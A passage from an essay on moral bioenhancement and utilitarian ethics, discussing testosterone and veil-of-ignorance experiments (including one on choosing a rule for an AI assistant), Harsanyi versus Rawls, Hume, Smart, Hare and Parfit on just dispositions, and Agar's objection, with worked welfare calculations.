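The model has been more useful for studying testosterone. Earlier studies had found that people with naturally high testosterone gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas. *Exogenous testosterone increases sensitivity to moral norms in moral dilemma judgements* (Brannon, Carr and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the hormone was the cause. The researchers gave 100 people a nasal dose of testosterone and another 100 a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Everyone then answered 24 dilemmas based on real events (UT Austin, *Testosterone has a Complicated Relationship with Moral Reasoning, Study Finds*).

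Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people given testosterone were less likely to choose a forbidden act that would have done more good than harm. In the model, this reflected greater sensitivity to norms, with no evidence of a change in C or I. People with naturally high testosterone were less sensitive to norms, as the earlier studies would suggest. The researchers think some other trait, perhaps psychopathy, is associated with both high natural testosterone and a disregard for norms.

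Not every trial has found the same effect. An earlier trial, mentioned in *Testosterone administration in females modulates moral judgment and patterns of brain activation* by Chen, Decety and colleagues, suggested that testosterone made people more utilitarian, depending on the relative lengths of their index and ring fingers, which some researchers use as a sign of exposure to the hormone before birth. Finger length is a rough indicator at best, and the trial by Brannon and colleagues is larger than most in this field, but it tested only a single dose in American students, so it doesn't settle the matter.

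If Brannon and colleagues are right, their trial comes closer than the serotonin studies to what Kudlek has in mind. Testosterone seems to have strengthened people's respect for a moral norm, so they more often refused to do harm for the greater good. But the same respect for norms should also make people more willing to help when a norm requires it. In the invented table, raising N lowers welfare in the first and last rows, where the director refuses to sacrifice the student or lets her spread a deadly virus. It raises welfare in the two middle rows, where the director no longer kills her to spare others stomach cramps, and lets her go home when cramps are the only danger. If all four situations were equally common and the stakes equally high, the gains and losses would cancel out. Researchers using the model deliberately present the four versions in equal numbers, so their experiments can't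 show how often anyone meets each one in real life.

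## When fair-minded reasoning favours the greater good

A judge who lets her cousin off a fine and an examiner who gives his friends better marks both act unjustly because they are not impartial. Impartiality is the part of justice that utilitarians share with everyone else. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* describes utilitarian impartiality as judging "from the point of view of the universe", with no extra weight for oneself, one's family or one's own group.

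Most people don't demand strict impartiality from everyone. Mill observed that we would sooner blame than praise a man who did no more for his family and friends than for strangers, if he could favour them without neglecting some other duty. We expect strict impartiality mainly from judges, officials and others who owe the same thing to everyone they deal with. In those roles, being fair and doing the most good both require ignoring who the people are.

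### One veil, two conclusions

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill, talented or not. They care only about how their own lives will go, but they can't tilt the principles in their own favour. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device before Rawls published his, but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

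Harsanyi thought the person choosing should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the option with the highest expected well-being. In a society of five people, they have a one in five chance of getting each person's level of well-being, so their expected well-being is the average of the five. If the same people will exist whichever option is chosen, the option with the highest average also has the highest total, so a selfish person behind Harsanyi's veil chooses as a utilitarian would.

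Rawls thought the person should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst position is best. A Pomona College course handout (2024) gives numbers for which the two rules disagree. The names of the societies are added here.

| Society | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 10 | 45 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 43 | 10 |
| Safer | 60 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 40 | 20 |

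With equal odds, the richer society is better by 43 to 40. Under maximin, the safer one is better by 20 to 10.

Rawls saw no objective grounds for assuming equal odds, because people behind his veil know nothing about probabilities. He argued that extreme caution makes sense if they also care little about gains above a secure minimum and might otherwise end up with a life they could hardly accept. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, answered that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it would take a tedious, badly paid job in New York rather than an excellent one in Chicago, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls could reply that travellers know roughly how rare crashes are, and that he meant the rule, like the difference principle, only for a society's basic institutions.

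*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists two ways to choose without probabilities besides maximin and equal odds. The first, minimising the greatest regret, gives a tie here, because a person who turned out to be A would lose 50 by having picked the richer society, and a person who turned out to be D would lose 50 by having picked the safer one. The second, Hurwicz's criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. It favours the richer society only if the best outcome gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

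Even a perfectly impartial person has to decide how cautious to be. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what to model, not about technical questions of probability. Rawls wanted to model free people who owe one another something in return for cooperating, while Harsanyi wanted to model an impersonal point of view, from which it makes no difference whose well-being is at stake.

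### The footbridge as a gamble

Harsanyi's version is easy to apply to the footbridge. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, five on the track and one on the bridge, and to say what they would want from a purely selfish point of view. Pushing the man kills him but saves the other five, so each person's chance of living is 5 in 6 if someone pushes him and 1 in 6 if nobody does, and a selfish person should want the push.

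The obvious objection is that this treats other people's deaths as one's own gamble. A patient who agrees to a risky operation accepts the danger for her own benefit, but the man on the bridge has agreed to nothing. He was never at risk from the trolley, and he gains nothing from the odds that an imaginary person would have had. This is the same as Rawls's complaint about the dentist's patient, and it is awkward for anyone who uses a veil of ignorance to defend pushing the man.

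A defender of the veil can reply that the man is biased because he knows where he stands. That is a good answer if he only wants more than his share, but a less good one if he thinks that nobody may use his body to stop a trolley. The exercise leaves that consideration out, because a selfish person behind the veil cares about being pushed only as one way of dying. The odds are also the same whether a bystander diverts the trolley on to one person or a surgeon kills a healthy patient for his organs, yet most people think these cases are very different. Someone who believes in constraints can therefore accept the veil as a fair way to distribute benefits but reject it as a way to decide what may be done to a person.

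### Reasoning first, judging afterwards

Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested whether the exercise changes what people think is right. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and registered their predictions for four in advance. Some participants first said what they would want if they might be anyone affected, then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma, without the veil. In the simpler experiments, control groups judged only the ordinary version.

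Besides the footbridge, the experiments included a hospital dilemma, in which taking one patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims, and a decision about whether a self-driving car should hit a wall and kill its passenger to avoid nine pedestrians. In a choice involving real money, American participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to a charity that would cure two people in India, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. According to the US radio programme Marketplace (2020), the researchers told people in the veil group that they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians.

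In all four cases, people who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the greater good. Suttie (2019) reports in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* that in the hospital case they also thought their choice was more moral. Greene told Suttie that the method "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity". If so, it works quite differently from a drug that strengthens altruism.

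The exercise also makes people do arithmetic and imagine themselves in several positions, and either might change their answers without making them more impartial. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, review experiments in which people who read a fuller account of the consequences gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. To control for these possible effects, Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with 735 people in which the comparison group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a 9 in 10 chance of being the car's passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. The group with fair odds afterwards gave more utilitarian answers about the car.

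This is a strong control, but a wish to be consistent could also produce the result. People who have just said that they want the car to protect its passenger may be reluctant to say the opposite a minute later. The same wish may explain why the exercise also changed answers in the simpler experiments. Perhaps people should be consistent here, since the point of the veil is that their moral judgement ought to match what they would selfishly want behind it.

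### The last ventilator

The next studies took place in the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) described a doctor with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived first, and a 25-year-old moments later. Whoever got the ventilator would live to 80, so it would give the older patient 15 more years and the younger one 55. Participants read that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it doesn't discriminate by age, while utilitarians prefer to save the most years of life.

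People in the veil group first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient. With those odds, giving the ventilator to the older patient would give them 7.5 extra years on average, and giving it to the younger one would give them 27.5. Everyone then judged whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. In the first study, which had 414 participants after exclusions, 66% of the veil group said yes, compared with 53% of the control group. In the second study, which had 1,256 participants, the figures were 61% and 53%.

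The second study was large enough to show whose minds had changed.

| Age of participant | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, older people were half as likely as young ones to approve of favouring the younger patient, but after it, age made no difference. The researchers conclude that the exercise removed a self-serving bias. Only 110 participants were over 60, and just 37 of those were in the veil group, so the figure for them is rough. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension test, and more people failed it in the veil group. When they included everyone, 55% of older people approved after the exercise, still well above the 33% in the control group.

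However, older people may have been moved by fairness as well as self-interest. "First come, first served" is also a principle of fairness, and many people sincerely think that a doctor should not choose between patients by age. For them, the exercise replaced one idea of fairness with another that did more good. It also failed to persuade some people who had nothing to gain by resisting. Among participants aged 18 to 30, 83% wanted the doctor to favour the younger patient when they imagined that they could be either patient, but only 62% then said that doing so was acceptable. At least a fifth of this age group therefore wanted something for themselves that they wouldn't call right. The objection about the footbridge relies on this distinction.

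The exercise changes what people judge to be fair, while Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen the desire to do what one judges fair. In the weighing model, the exercise changes the justice number but not the weight. The two changes could work together. If a 70-year-old hospital administrator came to think it fair to favour the young, a stronger sense of justice would make her more willing to adopt that policy, even though she might one day need a ventilator herself.

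### Helping with the harvest

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) also used a veil of ignorance, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, and got what looks like the opposite result. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bonus for every tree. Participants chose a rule for the group's AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible by helping in the dense fields or help the players who were worst off. Some knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out only afterwards.

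The researchers use odds ratios to report how much more often people behind the veil chose the rule that helps the worst off. If half of the people who knew their field chose that rule, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | Participants | What was particular to it | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with the harvest described | 9.3 |
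| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Bare labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The first study's estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The larger studies are a better guide. The fifth study suggests that wording matters. In the others, one rule told the assistant to collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged", which may have prompted people to think about fairness. People in the fifth study saw only charts of the harvests, and the veil made no clear difference to their choice, although those behind it still mentioned fairness more often.

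The researchers tested whether people behind the veil helped the worst off only because they were afraid of getting the worst field, by asking participants about their attitudes to risk and why they had chosen as they did. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political views for 2.5% or less, and whether people mentioned fairness for 51.2%. Even when participants knew that the other players were bots, fairness accounted for 29.8% and risk for 8.9%. These figures probably exaggerate the role of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just voted to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. But caution alone can't explain the result of an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues also cite. People behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when their choice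 affected others than when it affected only themselves.

Participants later got a new field at random and chose again, knowing their position. Some would now earn less by keeping their original rule. Among them, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. About 30% of those who had chosen to collect the most trees kept that rule, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so nobody actually earned less by keeping a rule.

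### Why the results differ

Huang, Greene and Bazerman told people to think selfishly behind the veil and then measured their moral judgement without it, whereas Weidinger and colleagues measured the choice people made behind the veil and didn't tell them to be selfish. In the second study, a selfish person with an equal chance of each field would have chosen the largest harvest, because it gives the highest expected bonus. Participants who helped the worst off were therefore not maximising their expected bonus.

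A more important difference may lie in what the larger total does to the person who comes off worst.

| Choice | Option with the larger total | Worst outcome under that option | Worst outcome otherwise | What people chose more often after or behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push the man; five live | Death | Death | The larger total |
| Donation | Cure two people in India | Blindness | Blindness | The larger total |
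| Ventilator | Treat the younger patient | Death at 65 | Death at 25 | The larger total |
| Harvest | Help in the dense fields | The poorest field gets no help | The poorest field gets help | Help for the worst off |

Maximin gives no answer in the footbridge case, because somebody dies whatever happens. The same is true of the donation case if we consider only blindness. Maximin and utilitarianism favour the same choice in the ventilator case, since it is worse to die at 25 than at 65. Someone who cared most about the worst off could therefore have chosen the greater good in each of these cases. Only the harvest case forced people to choose between Rawls's principle and Harsanyi's, and most people behind the veil chose Rawls's.

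So the experiments are compatible, and they support Harsanyi less than they seem to. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. But by the same reasoning, the harvest studies would support giving priority to the worse off. A better test would use a dilemma in which the option with the larger benefit leaves someone worse off than anyone under the other, such as a choice between saving ten people's legs and saving one person's life. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would have to decide whether a 10 in 11 chance of keeping a leg is worth a 1 in 11 chance of dying.

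People may not want to follow either rule strictly. Weidinger and colleagues mention experiments by Frohlich and others in which people behind a veil of ignorance preferred to combine the two, guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising the total above it. Many welfare states work in a similar way, and this approach would reduce total welfare less than strict maximin would.

The harvest gives Kudlek some support. The bonus was at most £1.50, so a few extra pence were probably worth about the same to each player, and the largest harvest produced slightly more welfare. People gave it up because they thought helping the poorest fields was fairer. If the trees had been a year's income, though, the extra ones would have been worth much more to people with poor harvests, and the fair rule might also have produced more welfare.

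### The girl on the waiting list

In the donation experiment, impartial reasoning worked against a preference for one's own compatriots. Compassion for a single person can distort choices similarly. In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played people a recorded interview with a terminally ill girl who was waiting for help from a charity. The girl was invented, but the listeners believed she was real. Some were asked to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. They could then move her off the waiting list to get help at once, ahead of children with stronger claims. Most of those who had imagined her feelings did so, while most of the others left the list alone.

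Those who moved her up the list also tended to agree that doing so was less moral. They knew what was fair but wanted something else more, and a stronger sense of justice should correct that weakness. Correcting it would also raise welfare if the children ahead of her needed the help more. Suppose the help is worth 6 units of well-being to the girl and 9 to the child whose place she takes. Someone who feels for the girl may count her well-being twice, giving her 12 against the other child's 9. A mild concern for fairness, worth 2, raises the case for the other child to 11, so the girl is still moved up. Doubling that concern to 4 raises it to 13, so the list stays as it is and total welfare is 3 units higher than if she had been moved.

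Strengthening altruism would not have helped. If the listener cared twice as much about both children but still favoured the girl, the comparison would be 24 against 18 before counting fairness. Doubling both altruism and fairness gives 24 against 22, so the girl still goes first. In this case the sense of justice has to grow faster than altruism to correct the favouritism.

*From ethics of care to psychology of care* attributes the selectivity of compassion to people's natural tendency to care most about those who resemble them or belong to their group. Principles such as Kant's and Rawls's require people to disregard that affinity. The preference can arise even when researchers divide strangers into groups on some trivial basis. In these "minimal groups", utilitarian choices were rarely impartial, according to the full title of the paper on minimal-group decisions.

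Oxytocin may strengthen this kind of partiality. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men either oxytocin or a placebo and presented dilemmas in which one person's death would save several others. The person to be sacrificed had either a Dutch name or a German or Arab one. The men who took oxytocin favoured the person with the Dutch name. In these and other experiments, the researchers found that the hormone mainly made people kinder to their own group and, to a lesser extent, harsher towards outsiders. However, a large replication in 2020 failed to confirm the well-known claim that oxytocin makes people more trusting, so the evidence of group bias also needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

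If the finding is right, oxytocin on its own would be a poor remedy for indifference to distant strangers. Adding a stronger sense of justice would help people who believe, like Batson's listeners, that their favouritism is unfair, but not people who think charity ought to begin at home. They see spending the $200 to cure one American as the just act, so a stronger desire to be just would make them even less likely to send the money to India.

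## Whether just dispositions do more good than maximising ones

Someone who takes a drug that strengthens their sense of justice may make choices under its influence for years, so we can learn little about the drug's effect on welfare from a single bad choice. A utilitarian has to count the effects of all those choices, and of other people learning how the person tends to behave. Several philosophers have argued that, when all these effects are counted, just people do more good than people who try to maximise welfare every time.

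### Why a harmful act of justice can belong to a useful scheme

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume admits that single acts of justice often do harm. His example is a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The man acts justly, but the public would have been better off if he had kept the money. Hume thinks the rule the man follows is still worth having, because society would collapse if nobody's possessions were secure, and possessions are secure only if people respect them without first asking who would use them best.

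Hume compares the convention of respecting property to two men rowing a boat. Neither has promised the other anything, but each pulls his oar because the other does. Similarly, people respect one another's property because they expect the same in return. Hume adds that if others did not follow his example, his own justice might do nothing but harm. Enhancing one person's sense of justice in a community of thieves could therefore have much worse effects than enhancing everyone's.

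Hume also argues that if everybody cared about others as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need rules of property, just as close friends often don't. A small increase in altruism wouldn't remove the need for these rules, because Hume thinks our benevolence towards strangers is far too weak to restrain greed, and our love for our families sets us against other families almost as much as selfishness does. That supports Persson and Savulescu's proposal to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice. But Hume's argument is about property and, by extension, other rules that people rely on. It doesn't show that society benefits when people insist on equal shares or make wrongdoers suffer.

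Mill makes a similar case for truthfulness in *Utilitarianism*. A lie may get someone out of a difficulty, but Mill thinks a sensitive conscience about lying is so useful that the lie isn't really expedient. He allows exceptions to the rule against lying.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) used the same idea to defend utilitarianism, which he later criticised. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had argued, as McCloskey later did, that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to deter others. Rawls replied that a judge and a legislator have different jobs. The legislator chooses laws by asking what will benefit society, while the judge looks at what the accused did and may punish him only if he broke the law.

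Carritt never says who would decide that an innocent man should hang, so Rawls imagines an institution that gives officials this power and calls it "telishment". During a crime wave, senior judges and ministers could secretly arrange for a court to convict an innocent man. Abuses of the power would be hard to detect, and people would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls compares this to a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy. He thinks a utilitarian legislator would almost certainly reject such an institution.

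This is a good argument against giving sheriffs permission to frame people, but it less clearly answers McCloskey, whose sheriff wants to break the rules once, in secret, to save hundreds of lives.

### Is it irrational to keep the rule?

Smart thought that a utilitarian should break a rule whenever doing so does more good. He accepted that a broken promise may weaken people's faith in promises, and that this damage usually decides the matter. But Smart (1956) argued that if breaking the promise still does more good after counting this damage, we must break it, even if it would be disastrous for everybody to break promises. To him, rules matter only as rules of thumb and as existing institutions whose effects we have to take into account. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* he accuses utilitarians who disagree of "rule worship". If the point of a rule is to increase welfare, it seems odd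 to follow it when we know that doing so will reduce welfare.

Rawls replies that this misunderstands promises. People make them so that others can plan, which works only if the person who promises gives up the freedom to reconsider the case on its merits. In his example, a son promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it could not weaken anyone's trust in promises, but the promise seems no less binding. If the son broke it and explained only that this was best on the whole, we would wonder whether he knew what a promise was. Rawls does allow the son to break the promise if keeping it would have extremely severe consequences.

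Smart could answer that the son understands promises and is asking whether to keep this one. A chess player can't move a rook diagonally and still be playing chess, but she can leave the game to help a neighbour who has fallen. By making an exception for severe consequences, Rawls admits that people sometimes have to step outside a practice. He and Smart disagree about how bad the consequences must be before people should do so.

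R. M. Hare's answer starts from people's usually limited knowledge. He divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow the general principles they grew up with, such as not stealing and not breaking promises (*Richard Hare*, a short account of his views). At the critical level, they decide which principles to have and what to do when two conflict. The London Review of Books' review of *Moral Thinking*, Hare's main book on the subject, explains that we need the everyday principles because we must often act with little time to think and imperfect knowledge. A person who is sure that a theft would do more good may well be wrong, and will do better on average by not stealing.

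*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) adds that people deceive themselves. Someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. So it is better if people are strongly disposed not to kill, even when they think that killing would do more good. Parfit thinks this disposition should give way only when people believe that killing would make things *very much* better.

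These arguments justify a good deal of rule-following, but they don't cover Smart's case, in which the person knows which act would do the most good. They may also cover fewer everyday cases than Hare hoped. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would need critical thinking very often. If so, making people keener to follow their rules would often strengthen both of the conflicting motives without helping them decide which to act on.

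### Good motives that lead to worse acts

Another reply accepts that Smart is right about the act. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, holds that one pattern of motives is morally better than another if it produces more welfare. He shows that people with the best motives may sometimes do what a direct utilitarian calls wrong.

In his example, an art lover called Jack visits the cathedral at Chartres and is so absorbed that he stays all day instead of one morning, although he knows he will miss dinner and have to drive at night, which he hates. He gets less pleasure from his last hour or so, spent looking at minor carvings, than he would have got by leaving earlier, so staying for it is wrong by direct utilitarian standards. But if Jack cared enough about maximising welfare to leave on time, he would probably have enjoyed the whole visit much less. His enthusiasm therefore does more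 good than harm, even counting the last hour.

Adams argues that Jack could be right to become enthusiastic and still wrong to linger in the cathedral, because lingering is a separate choice. A critic might object that we don't say a woman rightly jumped from a burning building but wrongly hit the ground. Adams answers that she can't change her mind in mid-air, whereas Jack could leave whenever he wanted. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997) that utilitarian theories of acts and of motives are consistent if we formulate them properly. Even if he is right, their consistency doesn't make Jack's last hour in the cathedral useful.

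In a more serious example from Parfit, Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child, although as a consequentialist she believes this makes the outcome worse and is therefore wrong. But she acts out of love, and it would be wrong for her to rid herself of that love, because parents' love does so much good. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing". A person with a strong sense of justice could say the same about returning the miser's fortune.

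The excuse may not hold in another of Parfit's cases, where Clare must choose between saving her child's life and saving several strangers. If she saves the child, it might have been better if she had never loved him. She could still say that she had no reason to expect such a choice and could not have stopped loving him in time. It might be best if parents' love switched off whenever more lives were at stake elsewhere, but Parfit says people can't control their motives this precisely.

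Drugs might one day allow some fine-tuning of motives. Kahane and Savulescu suggest adjusting serotonin so that a person might be more averse to harm in a school playground than on a hijacked plane. If a drug could make people just except when injustice would do more good, Parfit's excuse would no longer apply. But such people would be harder to trust. Anyone who knew that the sheriff had taken the drug would have to wonder, as under telishment, whether he might be framed next. So even perfectly tuned motives could do less good than slightly rigid ones if people found out about them.

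The best disposition for one person can also depend on what others are like. Parfit thinks that a world full of people who always tried to do the most good would probably be worse, because most happiness comes from love, work and other strong attachments. But since hardly anyone is like that, a few such people might do a lot of good. Kahane and Savulescu allow that some variety in harm aversion may be good, though they see no reason to think the current mixture is best. A treatment might therefore do good if a thousand people took it but harm if everyone did.

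### Which utilitarians should support enhancement

Kudlek thinks indirect utilitarians may support moral bioenhancement but direct ones probably won't, because enhancement changes people's dispositions, which are what indirect utilitarians evaluate. Someone with a stronger sense of justice is also more likely to behave as indirect utilitarians recommend, for example by refusing to tell a friend a comforting lie.

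The claim about indirect utilitarians seems right but incomplete, because they would need to know which disposition a drug strengthens. Hume's and Rawls's arguments support respect for property, promises and fair trials, but not a drug that makes people want revenge even when revenge does no good.

The claim about direct utilitarians is more doubtful. Giving someone a drug is an act, and a direct utilitarian judges it by its consequences, including everything the person later does because of it. If those consequences are better overall than those of any alternative, the direct utilitarian must give the drug, even while thinking some of the later acts will be wrong. Smart took much the same attitude to squeamish sheriffs, and Kudlek's case for enhancement relies on this reasoning. Direct and indirect utilitarians therefore need the same evidence about a drug's overall effects. If the effects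 are good, the two will disagree only about whether the enhanced person acts rightly in choosing a just act over one that would produce more welfare.

Persson and Savulescu are in a different position, because justice is one of the basic principles of their two-level theory. They therefore aim for some just acts that reduce welfare. They keep common-sense principles only for their good effects. In a passage that Kudlek quotes, they explain that they expect such effects because these principles may be so deeply embedded in human nature that people do best by living by something close to them.

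This leaves Persson and Savulescu with two defences, which cover different cases. If a drug makes people share more equally and the total falls, they can argue that the fairer distribution makes up for the loss, provided that moral reasoning shows that justice requires equality. If the drug makes people refuse to harm one person to help several, they can't argue this way, because they deny that harming is harder to justify than failing to benefit. They could defend the refusal only as Hume defends returning the miser's fortune, by claiming that the disposition does more good in the long run. And the drug would strengthen people's desire to do what they *now* think just, which depends largely on those common-sense principles. Much of Persson and Savulescu's case therefore depends on the same facts as the utilitarian's.

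### How many bad cases it would take

The weighing model can show what those facts would have to be. Doubling the weight on justice led the finder to return the wallet, which raised welfare by 5, and led the man to refuse to harm one person to help several, which lowered it by 8. Suppose that these are the only two kinds of choice that a drug changes, and that a fraction *p* of the changed choices are of the second kind. The average change in welfare is then

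5 × (1 − *p*) − 8 × *p* = 5 − 13*p*

Total welfare rises if *p* is less than 5/13, or about 38%. If the drug changed 100 choices and 38 of them were refusals to harm, welfare would rise by 6. With 39 refusals it would fall by 7.

Hume's argument would raise the break-even point. Suppose that each just act also adds 1 unit of welfare because people trust one another more. Returning the wallet then adds 6 units and the refusal reduces welfare by only 7, so the drug increases welfare if refusals make up less than 6/13 of the changed choices, or about 46%. If nobody knows about the act, as with the son's promise, it adds no trust and the original figure applies.

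The size of the losses matters more. In the model, the man rates the injustice of harming someone at −6. Before taking the drug, he does the harm if it raises total welfare by more than 6, and afterwards only if it raises welfare by more than 12. The drug therefore changes his choice only when the gain is between 6 and 12, so each refusal it causes loses at most 12. If every such refusal lost the full 12, the break-even point would be 5/17, or about 29%. His new disposition resembles the one Parfit recommends, a strong reluctance that gives way when the stakes are high enough.

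A person who comes to rule out the harm altogether would refuse to cause it however much welfare was lost. If one refusal lowered welfare by 800 units, it would cancel out the gain from 160 returned wallets.

Nobody knows how common each kind of case is, or how large the gains and losses are. Kahane and Savulescu are right that one example of a bad result, such as a passenger too averse to violence to tackle a terrorist, is very weak evidence about a drug's overall effect, and so is one example of a good result. Most people probably face more temptations to cheat than chances to sacrifice one person for several, which favours the drug. But people who run hospitals or set health budgets regularly choose between fairness and a larger total benefit, as in the choice between the two cancer tests, and their decisions affect thousands of others. The same treatment could therefore do good when given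 to shoppers and taxpayers but harm when given to officials.

### Agar's objection

The calculation assumes that a drug can change the weight on justice and leave everything else alone. The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts this. According to *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018), he thinks ordinary moral judgement depends on a delicate balance between reasoning and emotional intuition, so strengthening one part is likely to upset the balance and worsen people's judgement. He therefore doubts that pills or injections will ever directly produce better judgements or motives than people normally have.

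John Harris and Sarah Chan, who called serotonin a moral de-enhancer, have a similar worry. Anger at unfairness helps people protest and strike, so a drug that made everyone gentler might leave more injustice in place. Fabiano thinks Agar underestimates the difficulty, because morality depends on many tendencies, not just two. A drug that made individuals much more cooperative would probably make groups cooperate less with one another, since people who cooperate closely tend to favour their own side. The change might also be hard to undo, because a drug that alters what people want can alter whether they want to reverse it.

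One answer is that the present balance isn't especially good. Kahane and Savulescu doubt that evolution gave us the best possible motives, just as they doubt that it set serotonin at the best level. If they are right, a better balance probably exists, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to reach it, and a random change to something complicated usually makes it worse. Persson and Savulescu make this last point themselves when they explain why it is easier to harm a living thing than to improve it.

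Douglas offers a more practical answer, which Fabiano also reports. Moral education is unreliable too, and works only in suitable circumstances, such as when people aren't distracted or tempted. A drug taken in equally suitable circumstances might be no less reliable. Douglas's example is a judge who takes a drug to reduce an aversion to African Americans that the judge thinks is wrong. The judge has recognised an existing imbalance, and the drug weakens one feeling that distorts the judge's decisions. That seems much safer than strengthening a general desire for justice, which affects nearly everything a person does to others.

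Fabiano supports moral enhancement despite the risks and proposes guiding it by virtue theory, the part of ethics concerned with good character. Researchers would aim for a suitable balance between traits instead of more of any one trait. But Fabiano finds the existing versions of such a framework incomplete, so for now the proposal is a research programme.

### Climate change

Climate change is one of the dangers that led Persson and Savulescu to propose enhancement, and it is a good test of Agar's objection. Persson and Savulescu think that people feel responsible for a harm in proportion to how much of it they caused. If many people ruin a lawn by walking across it now and then, each feels much less guilty than someone who ruined it alone. A driver who adds a tiny fraction to the world's emissions therefore hardly feels responsible for the damage, although drivers together do a great deal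 of it.

Strengthening that person's sense of justice may not help much. Suppose a flight adds 10 to a traveller's welfare and, by warming the climate, takes 15 from other people's, spread so thinly around the world that nobody notices. Total welfare falls by 5, as it does when someone keeps a wallet. The finder of the wallet rated keeping it at −10 for justice, but the traveller has caused only a tiny part of the warming and rates the flight at −1. The table gives the traveller's score for flying. Staying at home scores 0.

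| | Usual desire for justice (weight 0.5) | Desire for justice doubled (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feels hardly responsible (−1) | 7 | 6.5 |
| Thinks the flight as unjust as keeping the wallet (−10) | 2.5 | −2.5 |

It takes both a stronger desire for justice and a better understanding of the harm to keep the traveller from flying. Persson and Savulescu similarly insist that enhancement and moral reasoning must work "in tandem". Reasoning might persuade the traveller that a small share of a vast harm is still a serious wrong, and enhancement would then make the traveller more likely to act on that belief.

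Agar's worry is clearest if we rely on the drug alone. The weight on justice would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 7.5 before the traveller stayed at home. At that weight, the man who could harm one person to help several would do so only if it raised welfare by more than 90, compared with more than 6 before. A drug strong enough to overcome people's weak sense of responsibility for the climate would make them extremely reluctant to cause any harm directly, even for a large gain in welfare.

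The older parts of the sense of justice could also hinder a climate agreement between countries. Poorer countries can fairly complain that richer ones caused most of the warming, and voters in richer countries can complain that others will keep polluting while they make sacrifices. Tit-for-tat encourages both to hold back until the other side does its part. If a drug made voters angrier about unfair terms, they might reject a flawed treaty that would leave everyone better off, like responders in the ultimatum game who turn down a low offer.

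According to Fabiano, Robert Sparrow thinks our global problems are social and political and don't come from faults in individual brains. Persson and Savulescu reply that all behaviour, including political behaviour, depends on brain activity, so changing the brain can change it. They are right, but this doesn't show that a drug would be more effective at changing how people vote than a carbon tax would be at changing how they travel. A tax makes people pay for the damage whether or not they feel responsible for it. The drug would be most useful if it made people willing to vote for the tax.

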